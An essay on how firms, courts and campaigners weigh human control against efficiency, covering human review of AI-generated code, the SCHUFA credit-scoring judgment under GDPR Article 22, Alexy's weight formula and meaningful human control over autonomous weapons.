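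The evidence on defects is less worrying. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares code from five agents with human code, and no class of security weakness is more common in the agents' pooled work than in the human code. Passwords and other credentials written directly into the code appear in 0.9 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 2.2 per cent of people's. The rate varies between agents, though, and Claude Code's was 3.3 per cent.

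### Putting speed and reading into one score

A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine goals measured in different units. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) lists it among the standard techniques of multi-criteria decision making, the study of choices with several goals. The firm measures each policy on each goal. Because changes per day and percentages are on different scales, it usually divides each measurement by a reference figure so that they all run from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each measurement by a weight for the goal's importance and adds the products.

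Suppose a firm is choosing between two policies. Under policy A it ships 20 changes a day and a person reads all of them. Under policy B it ships 50 a day and a person reads half. The managers think speed and reading are equally important, so they give each a weight of 0.5. They divide speed by 50, because that is the faster policy's rate:

A: 0.5 × (20 ÷ 50) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.70

B: 0.5 × (50 ÷ 50) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

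Policy B wins. A colleague points out that the firm's systems can handle 100 changes a day and divides by 100 instead:

A: 0.5 × (20 ÷ 100) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60

B: 0.5 × (50 ÷ 100) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50

Now policy A wins, although the policies and the weights are the same.

The divisor helps set the rate at which the score trades speed for reading. When the firm divides by 50, one extra change a day adds as much to the score as two percentage points of reading. When it divides by 100, an extra change is worth one percentage point. Policy B offers 30 more changes a day than A and 50 points less reading, so it wins if each change is worth more than about 1.67 points. Dividing by 60 gives exactly that rate, so the policies tie. The managers' belief that the two goals are "equally important" does not determine which rate to use.

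Adding an option that nobody wants can even change the result. Suppose someone adds policy C, under which the firm ships 100 changes a day and nobody reads any of them. If each policy's rate is divided by the fastest policy's rate, the divisor rises from 50 to 100. Policy C scores 0.50 and loses, but adding it makes A win instead of B.

A careful analyst can avoid these accidents. She asks the managers whether going from 20 to 50 changes a day would be a bigger improvement than going from half the changes read to all of them, rather than which goal is more important. She then sets the weights to match their answer, and rescaling no longer affects the ranking. But her question is almost the same as whether B is better than A, so if there are only two policies, the score repeats what the managers already told her. The score is more useful when there are two hundred policies, because it applies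 the managers' answer consistently to policies they haven't considered one by one.

The firm also has to decide what counts as review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the figure for human review would be 68 per cent if a silent approval counted and 21 per cent if a person had to write something. AI reviewers make human review harder to measure. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent after it introduced an AI reviewer. The comments may help the person who still makes the final decision, but the 54 per cent does not measure human control because it includes comments written by AI.

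### What the extra speed is worth

Including speed in the score assumes that shipping more changes is good, but the value of efficiency seems to depend on what it produces. Sending twice as many fraudulent emails per hour, for example, is not twice as good. If all of efficiency's value comes from its results, then efficiency itself does not compete with human control, and the firm should compare control with what the extra changes do for its customers and staff.

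Efficiency is probably nearly always worth something because people nearly always have a good use for what it saves, not because waste is bad in itself. People do dislike a meeting that takes two hours to settle a five-minute question, even when they had nothing else planned, and programmers admire a short solution to a long problem. But some of this admiration may be for elegance, which is a separate value. Nobody calls a walk in the park inefficient because it ends where it began, and most of the objection to waste disappears when nobody could have used the time for anything better.

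A score can include things that are valuable only as a means to something else, just as firms sensibly count money even though it is only worth what people can do with it. But it is a mistake to count both the means and the end. If a score has one term for changes shipped and another for features that customers use, a useful feature counts twice, and human review is weighed against both.

As developers at He and colleagues' company used AI more, their bug fixes grew 2.6-fold while their pull requests as a whole grew 1.8-fold. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-generated code. If the defects were new, part of the measured gain in speed would consist of repairs to the AI's own code. Code also doesn't help customers while it waits for review. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, describes review as the next bottleneck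 once AI has sped up the writing. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, supports a similar view with a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which draws on data from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

Reading code is largely a means too, since people read it to catch defects and to learn how the program works. A value monist would say the same of all human control. For a firm that sells photo filters, speed and reading may both matter only through their effects on profit, and then money works as a common unit. The firm cannot predict how much an unread change will cost, but this is ordinary uncertainty, which better data would reduce.

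The case is different if the code decides housing benefit or controls a drug pump. Residents and patients may be entitled to have somebody who understands and can answer for the program that controls their benefits or medication, whatever happens to the supplier's profits. Replacing "speed" with its results makes the choice clearer, but it doesn't produce a common unit. Thirty extra changes a day might mean shorter waits for applicants and lower bills for the council, but both would still have to be weighed against having a person who understands how the program decides.

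### Discarding policies without weights

A firm that distrusts its weights can still rule out some policies without them. In Pareto optimisation, it discards every policy that is worse than another on at least one goal and better on none. Suppose that under policy D the firm ships 18 changes a day and a person reads 80 per cent of them. Under policy A, it ships more changes and a person reads a larger share, so the firm can drop D without knowing how much human review is worth relative to speed. It can't choose between A and B this way, because each is better on one goal. The policies that remain form the Pareto front.

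Wang describes a case with much higher stakes, the allocation of donor livers. Sharing a liver over a wider area gives the sickest patients a fairer chance, but the longer journey puts the organ at risk. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules on historical US data and recorded the deaths, the differences in access between regions and the transport distances under each. They could then discard any rule that did worse than another on some measures and better on none. They left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers because the method offers no way to make it.

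Pareto optimisation cannot distinguish an easy choice from a hard one. Suppose that under policy E the firm ships 51 changes a day and nobody reads any of them. Policy E stays on the front beside B because it ships 51 changes instead of 50, although hardly any manager would give up all that reading for one more change. In Wang's more extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal.

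### Why neither method can find a hard choice

Wang argues that neither weighted sums nor Pareto optimisation can identify options that are unranked in the sense used here. A weighted sum gives every policy a number, so any two policies must be either equal or one better than the other. Pareto optimisation keeps both policies when they are unranked, but it also keeps both when they are equal or when one is clearly better overall but worse on some goal, and no later step in the process distinguishes these cases.

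The small-improvement test shows the fault in the weighted sum. Suppose the firm divides speed by 60, so that A and B tie. A supplier then offers B+, which ships 51 changes a day with half of them read, and B+ scores higher than A. Managers who struggled to choose between A and B would probably not be swayed by one more change a day. If they are right, A and B were unranked, and the tie was an artefact of the arithmetic.

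The firm has to adopt some policy in any case, but Wang gives several reasons why this still matters. Experts could be certain, and agree, that no single set of weights is correct, and a system that needs exact weights would misrepresent what they think. People would also distrust a decision-maker that never found anything hard. If Sartre's pupil had seen at once whether to join the Free French or stay with his mother, we would suspect that he had missed something. We could reasonably suspect the same of a dashboard that shows 0.75 for B and 0.70 for A. Those scores may lead the managers to stop discussing the policies when they most need to.

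As a remedy, Wang suggests using several scores with slightly different weights, each representing one acceptable view of the trade-off, and recommending a policy only if it ranks highest on all of them. Suppose three scores value an extra change a day at 1, 1.5 and 2 percentage points of reading. The 30 extra changes under B are then worth 30, 45 and 60 points, against a loss of 50. A ranks higher on two scores and B on one, so the system reports a hard choice. If B shipped 51 changes a day, the result would still be split, as the small-improvement test requires. At 80 changes a day, B would rank higher on all three.

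This improves on a single score, but somebody has to choose the acceptable weights. If the highest rate were 1.6 instead of 2, A would score higher on all three and the choice would no longer look hard. Wang holds that a truly hard choice, which has no correct rate to discover, differs from one where a correct rate exists but the firm does not know it. That may be right, but the scores would disagree in the same way in both cases.

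The argument is about systems that optimise over options, such as a program that decides which code changes a person needs to review. Wang does not apply it directly to large language models, which power coding agents, because they generate text rather than choose among options by scoring them. Wang also does not think a system should hand every hard choice back to a person. A self-driving car that did so would be dangerous, and a review system that did so could recreate the queue it was meant to shorten. Resolving a hard choice is a further problem, which for Wang means coming to prefer one option through deliberation.

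### Whether a choice reveals a rate of exchange

Many economists would say that the firm already trades review for speed at some rate, whatever it believes about incommensurable values, because by adopting B over A it accepts 50 points less reading in exchange for 30 more changes a day. A reader who commented on McCay's *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* argues more broadly that every action carries some chance of trading one such value for another, so anyone who really thought them incommensurable would be unable to act.

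Bontempi turns the idea into a method. Bontempi assumes that if people accept how an automated system behaves, its behaviour is the best available according to some weighted sum of their goals. An observer can then infer the weights from that behaviour. In Bontempi's hypothetical example, a driver in Naples who accepts the driving style of a car trained on empty roads in Arizona implicitly gives human life less weight than the car's designers did.

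The method can be exact. Suppose a program gives each change a risk score and the firm sends those above a threshold to a person. Of 1,000 changes, 50 have a serious defect and 950 are sound. Lowering the threshold slightly would send readers 2 per cent more of the defective changes, which is one change, and 1 per cent more of the sound ones, which is 9.5. If the firm has chosen its threshold so that it would gain nothing by moving it either way, one missed defect must be about as bad in its eyes as 9.5 needless readings. In Bontempi's terms, the ratio of the two losses is

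loss from a needless reading ÷ loss from a missed defect = (2 ÷ 1) × (50 ÷ 950) ≈ 0.105

This information is useful and may shock the managers, but it depends on the assumption that the firm chose the best threshold by its own standards. If an engineer kept the supplier's default setting, the figure of 9.5 is not evidence of what the firm values. The method can't prove that people have a rate of exchange, because it assumes they do.

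A single choice also doesn't reveal an exact rate of exchange. Adopting B can show only that an extra change a day is worth at least 1.67 points of reading. Any inferred rate also depends on how review is measured. At He and colleagues' company, output rose by 23.1 pull requests per developer per month, while the share with any human review fell by 21 points and the share with a written comment fell by 18. An observer could say that the company gave up a point of review for every 1.1 extra pull requests by the first measure, or for every 1.3 by the second, and the company's conduct doesn't show which rate it was using.

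Wang adds that choices don't show whether there was a preference behind them. A traveller's booking for Lisbon over Barcelona looks the same whether they preferred Lisbon, picked at random between unranked cities, or formed a preference only after long thought.

Economists have a better argument for using a rate. Suppose one team would ship one more change for each hour of reading it gave up, and another team would ship three more. If the firm moves an hour of reading from the second team to the first, it does the same amount of reading and ships two more changes. A firm whose teams trade speed for reading at very different rates may therefore be getting less than it could. This is a good reason to be consistent, at least where an hour of reading matters equally in both teams, but not if the first team writes menu text and the second handles payments. Even where the hours matter equally,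 the firm chooses a consistent rate for its own convenience, and that rate could be wrong for every team.

The same is true of the commenter's worry about paralysis. People can act for reasons without an exchange rate between values, because many options are clearly better than others overall, and unranked options still have reasons in their favour.

### Trading in a circle

Decision theorists have another argument that leaving options unranked is irrational. Suppose the firm leaves A and B unranked. Policy A+ is the same as A except that the firm ships 22 changes a day, and a person still reads all of them. A+ is better than A, but the firm does not find it better than B.

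The firm starts with A+. In spring a consultant proposes B, and the firm agrees because B is no worse. In autumn another consultant proposes A, and the firm agrees for the same reason. It has gone from 22 fully read changes a day to 20, gained nothing and paid two fees. This is called a money pump, because a trader could use such a sequence to take money from someone. A firm with complete preferences, which for any two options either prefers one or is indifferent, would have avoided this. If it had been indifferent between A and B, it would have preferred A+ to B and refused the first change. If it had preferred B to A, it would have refused the second.

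Defenders of unranked options point out that the firm was permitted, but not required, to accept each proposal. This is true, but it does not fully answer the complaint that a rational way of choosing should not even permit such a loss.

A better reply is that the firm can follow a rule of refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. In autumn it would remember A+ and refuse A. The firm loses nothing by refusing, because A was no better than B, which it already had. Critics object that the past should not affect a choice between options that are the same from now on. This objection would be serious if the rule made people reject something better. But when the options are unranked, their merits don't determine the choice, and it is hard to see why it would be irrational for the firm to decide based on its past choices.

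Even a successful money pump would show only that the firm ought to put its policies in some complete order, which requires no common unit for speed and reading. It would not determine which order the firm should choose, since a firm that ranked reading far above speed would be as safe from the two consultants as one that did the opposite.

### How small concessions add up

To follow this rule, the firm has to remember what it gave up, and in practice it may not. The chief technology officer in He and colleagues' study asked for twice as many pull requests. The researchers do not report that anyone decided people should comment on about half as large a share of them. Each step that followed was a sensible response to the queue: reviewers with twice the load approved more changes without comment, AI tools took over some of the checking, and late in the study the company began approving some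 changes automatically.

Steps like these add up partly because people compare each one with the current situation and not with where they started. A firm that reduced its reading by a tenth every quarter would be doing about 35 per cent as much after ten quarters, without any meeting having discussed a cut of 65 per cent. And if nobody can say exactly how much reading is enough, nobody can object that a particular cut goes too far.

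Giving up some human review can also make it look better to give up more. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". Reviewers who have lost touch with a program will find fewer of its defects, so little will seem to be lost by dropping their review. Managers may estimate that loss correctly and still be misled, because reviewers who had kept reading the code would have found more.

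Gradual loss of control is not always a mistake. Programmers long ago stopped reading the machine instructions that compilers produce from their code, and few of them regret it. But a compiler follows fixed rules, and the programmers' decisions are in the source code, which people can still read. An agent that turns a one-line request into a thousand lines of code makes many of those decisions itself, and people may not know what it decided unless someone reads the code.

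A firm can find out which kind of change it has made by comparing its present arrangements as a whole with those of two years ago and asking whether it would have accepted the difference in one step. The answer may well be yes, in which case the concessions were harmless. This comparison needs no rate of exchange, but someone has to make it while the firm can still return to policy A, which may be impossible once the people who understood the code have left.

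He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for how much and how closely people review, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Few firms seem to have done so. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of engineers and engineering leaders. Only 14 per cent said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 47 per cent said agents reviewed their own code. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in the subject, though no obvious interest in the 47 per cent figure.

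Bodkin and colleagues propose a stronger check for leading AI developers, whose agents increasingly write the code for the next generation of AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. The scheme might need fairly few audits. If people failed to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one case, because the chance of missing every time is 0.75 to the power of 17. No developer has tried the scheme yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition could lead companies to weaken it through another series of small concessions.

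## Automated credit scores: how courts balance a human decision against efficiency

Banks in the European Union have less freedom than software firms to give up human review for speed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts important decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. This protection is a right of the person affected, so a loan applicant can rely on it even if the bank's staff would prefer to leave the decision to the computer.

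### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders how likely people are to pay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts their behaviour from the group's. The resulting probability is their score. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad account of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

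OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint, so she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, whether calculating such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Lawyers usually call the CJEU's ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

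Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

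The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. It interpreted "decision" broadly, partly because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low, so the score plainly affects her.

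The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the logic of its scores, because it would not have made a decision. The bank would have that duty but generally could not fulfil it, because SCHUFA had not told it how it calculated the score.

Under this approach, a decision is not human merely because a bank employee is involved. An employee who can overrule a low score but almost never does is in a similar position to the caseworker who has a stop button but must handle forty files an hour. The Court didn't say how often employees must depart from the score before it no longer counts as the decision. A bank that followed the score in 60 per cent of cases could argue that its employees made the decisions, which SCHUFA's customers could not.

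The Court did not weigh OQ's interest in a human decision against the speed or cost of scoring. It read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Efficiency counts only if it falls under one of the exceptions. High accuracy does not create an exemption either, because a national law that authorises automated decisions must give people access to human intervention as well as require sound statistical methods that keep errors low.

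Companies need a legal ground for processing personal data. They can rely on their own legitimate interests unless the person's interests or rights override them, so the two sides must be weighed against each other. The CJEU held that national legislators may not fix the result of this balancing in advance. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated how businesses use scores and not how agencies produce them.

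### Article 22 and the AI Act in 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A bank could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in areas such as credit and employment, and human intervention to become a formality.

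The proposal is not law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament agrees its own position. Until the member states and Parliament agree on a text, the SCHUFA judgment's reading of Article 22 stands.

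Article 22 of the GDPR restricts when a computer may decide alone, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to ensure that the people overseeing a computer can intervene. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include most tools for assessing people's creditworthiness, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the habit of trusting its output, override it and stop it. The article also calls for more oversight where the risks are greater.

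Banks and their suppliers do not have to meet this duty yet. EU legislators handled the AI part of the package separately and adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for high-risk systems. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as credit scoring, and the later one AI built into regulated products.

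### Suitability, necessity and balancing

Suppose an EU member state passes a law that lets banks refuse loans automatically, and an applicant challenges it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows legislators to limit rights only in proportionate ways. Courts in many countries apply a similar test to limits on constitutional and human rights. After checking that the law has a legitimate aim, such as cheaper and faster credit, the judges ask three questions in order.

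Courts first ask whether the law is suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve its aim at all. The law would fail this test if automated refusals saved neither time nor money.

The judges then ask whether the law is necessary, meaning that no other measure would achieve the aim equally well while interfering less with the right. An applicant could suggest that computers approve loans but only people refuse them. The bank would probably reply that paying people to consider every refusal costs more, so the alternative does not achieve the aim equally well. If the judges accept this, the law passes the test, because necessity rules out only interference that gains nothing. Robert Alexy, the German legal theorist with the best-known account of proportionality, therefore compares this step and the previous one to Pareto optimisation.

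The last step is balancing, or proportionality in the strict sense. The judges must decide whether cheaper and faster credit justifies the loss of a human decision, although automated and human decisions are each better in one respect. Under Alexy's rule, the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy later turned the rule into a formula. In its full version, the weight of one principle relative to another in a particular case is

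weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the first principle, here the applicant's claim to a human decision. I₂ is how important it is to satisfy the second principle, here efficient lending. Alexy judges this importance by how badly the second principle would suffer without the measure. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). W₁ and W₂ are the principles' abstract weights, meaning their importance apart from the case. R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side, scored 1 if they are certain, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false. The first principle prevails if the result is above 1, and the second prevails if it is below 1.

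If the abstract weights are equal and the facts are certain, only the two grades matter. Suppose the judges regard an unexplained refusal by a computer as a serious interference (4), because the applicant may lose a home she had arranged to buy and nobody will hear her. They regard somewhat cheaper and faster loans as a moderate benefit (2):

4 ÷ 2 = 2

The human decision prevails, and the judges strike down the law. Another panel notes that she can apply to other lenders and grades the interference as moderate:

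2 ÷ 2 = 1

This is a tie, and Alexy holds that judges should leave ties to the legislature. The law permitting automated refusals would therefore survive, and so would a law forbidding them if the banks challenged it. Regrading one side by a single step has moved the decision from the court to the legislature.

The numbers do no work in this example, since "serious beats moderate" would lead to the same verdict. They start to matter when the facts are uncertain. Suppose the interference is serious but the evidence for it is only plausible, while the evidence for a moderate benefit is certain. On Alexy's scale the result is a tie. On two other scales that keep the same three grades in the same order, it is not:

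Scale 1, 2, 4: (4 × ½) ÷ (2 × 1) = 1

Scale 1, 2, 3: (3 × ½) ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.75

Scale 1, 3, 9: (9 × ½) ÷ (3 × 1) = 1.5

The second scale favours automated refusals, and the third favours the human decision. Alexy defends doubling on the ground that rights resist interference more and more strongly as it becomes more severe. That is a good reason to widen the gaps between grades, but not to double rather than triple the value at each grade. As with the software firm's weighted sum, the choice of scale can decide the case even though it seems like a technical detail.

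### Lines and rocks

The best-known objection to judicial balancing comes from a US Supreme Court case, *Bendix Autolite v Midwesco* (1988). The majority weighed Ohio's interest in a rule about suing companies from other states against the burden it put on interstate trade. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the outcome but rejected the method, arguing that the two interests had no common measure and that weighing them was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

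Other judges have had the same difficulty. *Judging Without Scales* (Grant, 2014) cites a British terrorism case in which Lord Brown could not see quite how to balance the length of a curfew against how socially isolated the man was. Sir Philip Sales, then a High Court judge, argued that proportionality makes courts weigh wholly incommensurable values, which increases uncertainty and hands practical decisions to judges.

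Scalia's comparison of a line's length with a rock's weight is not quite fair, because it names no respect in which to compare them. A removal man can easily say whether a long ladder or a heavy stone is harder to get up the stairs. Similarly, judges ask whether a law is justified, not whether it contains more privacy than efficiency.

The philosopher John Mackie had already made a better argument in 1977, against Ronald Dworkin's view that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer. Mackie asked whether Peter is more like his brother James or his brother John. Peter may resemble James in some ways and John in others, with no reason to give either set of likenesses more weight. Finding one more likeness to James would not settle the question, although it would if the two sets had been exactly balanced. This is a version of the small-improvement test, and it challenges the assumption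 that the options can be ranked as well as the assumption that they share a unit of measurement. If two legal outcomes are related as James and John are, judges cannot avoid the problem by giving up measurement and asking only which outcome is better.

In *Evans*, Ms Evans and her partner had embryos frozen before doctors removed her ovaries. The couple separated and he withdrew his consent, which British law allowed either of them to do at any time before implantation. Without the embryos she could not have a genetically related child. An English appeal judge, Lord Justice Sedley, thought that weighing her interests against his would mean balancing "two entirely incommensurable things". The European Court of Human Rights upheld the law, partly because an absolute rule gave certainty and spared judges from weighing such interests case by case. The dissenting judges had no hesitation in ranking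 her right above his.

Grant asks why, if this reasoning is sound, judges do not prefer fixed rules in all the other cases where they balance values without a common measure. The reasoning also supports having a clear rule without showing which one. A rule that neither partner could withdraw consent after fertilisation would have been just as clear. Article 22 is likewise clearer than case-by-case weighing, since banks know in advance that they need a person or an exception. But a rule that computers may always refuse loans would have provided as much certainty, so the choice between the two rules has to rest on how they affect applicants and borrowers.

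### What the grades compare

Alexy replies to Scalia that judges compare how seriously the measure affects each principle, never the principles themselves, and that "serious" and "moderate" mean the same thing on both sides. Even Scalia's line and rock could be compared this way, since a 300-kilometre line is very long for a line and a ten-gram rock is light for a rock.

Grading the interference and the reason for it separately works well in some cases. One of Alexy's examples is the German law that makes tobacco companies print health warnings on their packets. The warnings barely interfere with the companies' freedom to do business, and the dangers of smoking are grave. Hardly anyone needs a theory of value to see that the law is justified, and the two grades explain why it is.

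It is less clear what "serious" is relative to. Judges might grade each interference on its own principle's scale, as with the line and the rock. Then a serious setback to a minor principle could score 4 and a moderate setback to a vital one 2. A law forbidding banks to choose the colour of their application forms would completely destroy that freedom, but nobody would think this worse than a moderate restriction on free speech. Alexy's abstract weights are supposed to correct for such differences, but setting them requires comparing the importance of the principles themselves. Bruce Chapman proposes satisfying each value to an equal proportion of its own maximum, and Grant similarly objects that this rule makes sense only if the values are equally important.

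Alternatively, the grades might measure importance on a scale that all principles share. Alexy says judges compare principles by their importance for the constitution, and the Israeli judge Aharon Barak proposes marginal social importance, meaning how much difference the measure makes to what society cares about. On a shared scale, a grade of "serious" does outrank a grade of "moderate". But judges have already compared the applicant's loss with the borrowers' gain to assign the grades, so applying the formula only repeats their decision.

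Grant also objects that social importance consists of many separate goods, so it cannot be a single standard. This objection goes too far, because justice also has many parts and we can still rank the two immigration policies by it.

Grading therefore hides part of the judgement it is meant to explain, but judges can reveal much of it by giving reasons for each grade. The panel that called the refusal a moderate interference assumed that the applicant could go elsewhere. If most lenders rely on the same agency, she will face the same low score at other banks, and the interference looks serious. The judges can settle that point with evidence. They may also disagree about whether someone suffers a serious loss when a computer correctly refuses her a loan she could never have repaid. One judge thinks little is lost if the decision was right, while another thinks being heard matters most to people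 who are about to be refused. Evidence about lenders won't settle that disagreement, and a grade of 2 or 4 doesn't show what it is about.

### Boot's argument against principled compromise

Boot (2020), in *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values*, argues that values with no common measure allow no principled compromise, meaning a trade-off that people reach rationally, for instance by giving each value the weight that reason requires. On this view, a court or legislature that cannot rank the two sides cannot find a fair middle between them either. People who speak of "striking the right balance" assume that such a trade-off is possible. Two people haggling over a price of 300 or 400 pieces of silver can meet at 350, because both positions are measured in silver, but fairness and welfare, or equity and efficiency in health care, have no such halfway point.

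Boot imagines an egalitarian policy and a series of less fair policies, each producing more welfare than the last. The policies that produce much more welfare than the egalitarian policy are better than it, and those that produce only slightly more are worse. For some policies in between, neither option is better. The same comparison applies to credit. Suppose one option is a human decision on every refusal, and the others are automated systems that save borrowers between 0.01 and 5 percentage points of interest. The human decision is clearly better than a saving of 0.01 points, and perhaps clearly worse than a saving of 5.

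Suppose also that savings of 0.5 and 0.7 points both fall in the middle zone. By the small-improvement test, the human decision is then not exactly as good as either saving, or any other in the zone. No saving is therefore equal in value to the human decision, and Boot adds that none is even roughly equal, because the zone can be wide. Reasonable people can give the two values very different weights without making a mistake. They can still compromise, but where they settle will be partly arbitrary, and whoever loses will have a complaint that the winner's gain does not resolve, which Boot calls an ethical deficit.

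The argument is convincing only about the middle of the ladder. Boot accepts that reason rules out the policies at either end, so a legislature that abolished human decisions to save borrowers 0.01 points would be making a mistake, not just an arbitrary choice. "No principled compromise" means that no single point is correct, but principle can still help a good deal in deciding which points are wrong.

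Boot mentions a possible exception, John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. In Boot's example, the poorest group earns 200 under the egalitarian policy, 100 under the welfare policy and 300 under the difference principle, while average incomes are 400, 800 and 700 respectively. The difference principle selects the third policy because the poorest earn the most under it, so no one has to decide how much fairness a unit of income is worth. G. A. Cohen objected that the principle also permits enormous undeserved gaps. It ranks a society whose poorest earn 200 and richest 10,000 above one whose poorest earn 100 and richest 200. Someone who finds that gap unacceptable has to go back to weighing the values against each other.

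A credit regulator could apply Rawls's idea and allow automated refusals only if they make life better for the people who find it hardest to borrow. But Rawls's comparison is simple because it compares groups only by income. Under automated lending, a poor applicant might get a cheaper loan but lose her chance to explain a missed payment. To decide whether she is better off, the regulator still has to weigh the loan against the chance to explain, and the two share no common measure.

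### How far balancing can go

Some theorists think rights should not be balanced at all and should defeat any gain in efficiency, much as campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons want human control to prevail whatever the military advantage. Grant defends balancing, but only where moral reasoning can show that one outcome is better. Where the outcomes are unranked, the case falls within what he calls a range of reasonableness, in which judges can reasonably decide either way and the choice is in one sense arbitrary. Even a large improvement on one side may leave a case within this range.

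Alexy's three grades only partly capture this. They are so coarse that a slightly better scoring system still counts as a moderate benefit and the tie remains, as the small-improvement test requires. But if the benefit grows enough to count as serious, it outweighs any moderate interference under the formula, whereas on Grant's view the options might still be unranked.

Judges have to decide even when the values share no common measure, and the law can give them reasons that the values do not, such as an earlier ruling. Joseph Raz thinks precedent is useful here because it assures the public that judges are not imposing their own tastes. Andrei Marmor replies that courts should sometimes be free to choose differently in similar cases, since a plural society benefits from trying more than one answer. For credit, Raz has the better argument. If two applicants had the same score and history,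 and only one was granted a human decision because their cases went to different courts, the other would have good reason to resent it. Grant warns, however, that respect for precedent is only one consideration, and it may be no easier to rank against the merits of the case than the original values were against each other.

A legislature can also choose within the range, and it has the advantage that voters can remove it. Boot agrees that public deliberation makes such a choice legitimate, particularly if the majority gives reasons that the losers can recognise as relevant. But he thinks an ethical deficit remains, because the losing claim was no weaker than the winning one. If he is right, a parliament that allows automated refusals still owes something to the people they affect. Someone in OQ's position would have to be given the factors and weights that SCHUFA kept secret, or at least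 enough of them to know what to contest.

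## Autonomous weapons: putting human control first

Many campaigners against autonomous weapons believe that a person must decide whether to kill someone, even if a machine would decide faster and make fewer mistakes. They rank human control above efficiency and accuracy, which is possible without measuring all three in a common unit.

### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without an operator taking part in those steps. This is close to the definition in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). The definition still applies if a person describes the targets in advance. Whoever activates such a weapon may therefore not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*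 (2026) explains.

Suppose an army wants to stop ammunition lorries on a road that civilians also use. Under option A, an operator watches video from a drone and approves each strike. Under option B, a commander gives the drone an area, a time limit and a description of the lorries, and the drone attacks whatever matches.

Weapons like the drone in option B gave rise to the demand for "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013 by calling for such control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" is there because a person can take part in an attack and control very little of it. An operator who has two seconds to approve each strike, and sees only a green box around a lorry, is hardly better placed to control the outcome than the caseworker with forty files an hour.

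Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, reports three purposes that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini assign to human control over weapons. It is meant to let people step in when a weapon malfunctions, ensure that someone is responsible for what the weapon does, and keep decisions about people's lives, bodies and property in human hands. People would rarely need to step in if a weapon were very reliable, but its reliability would not reduce the need to keep those decisions in human hands.

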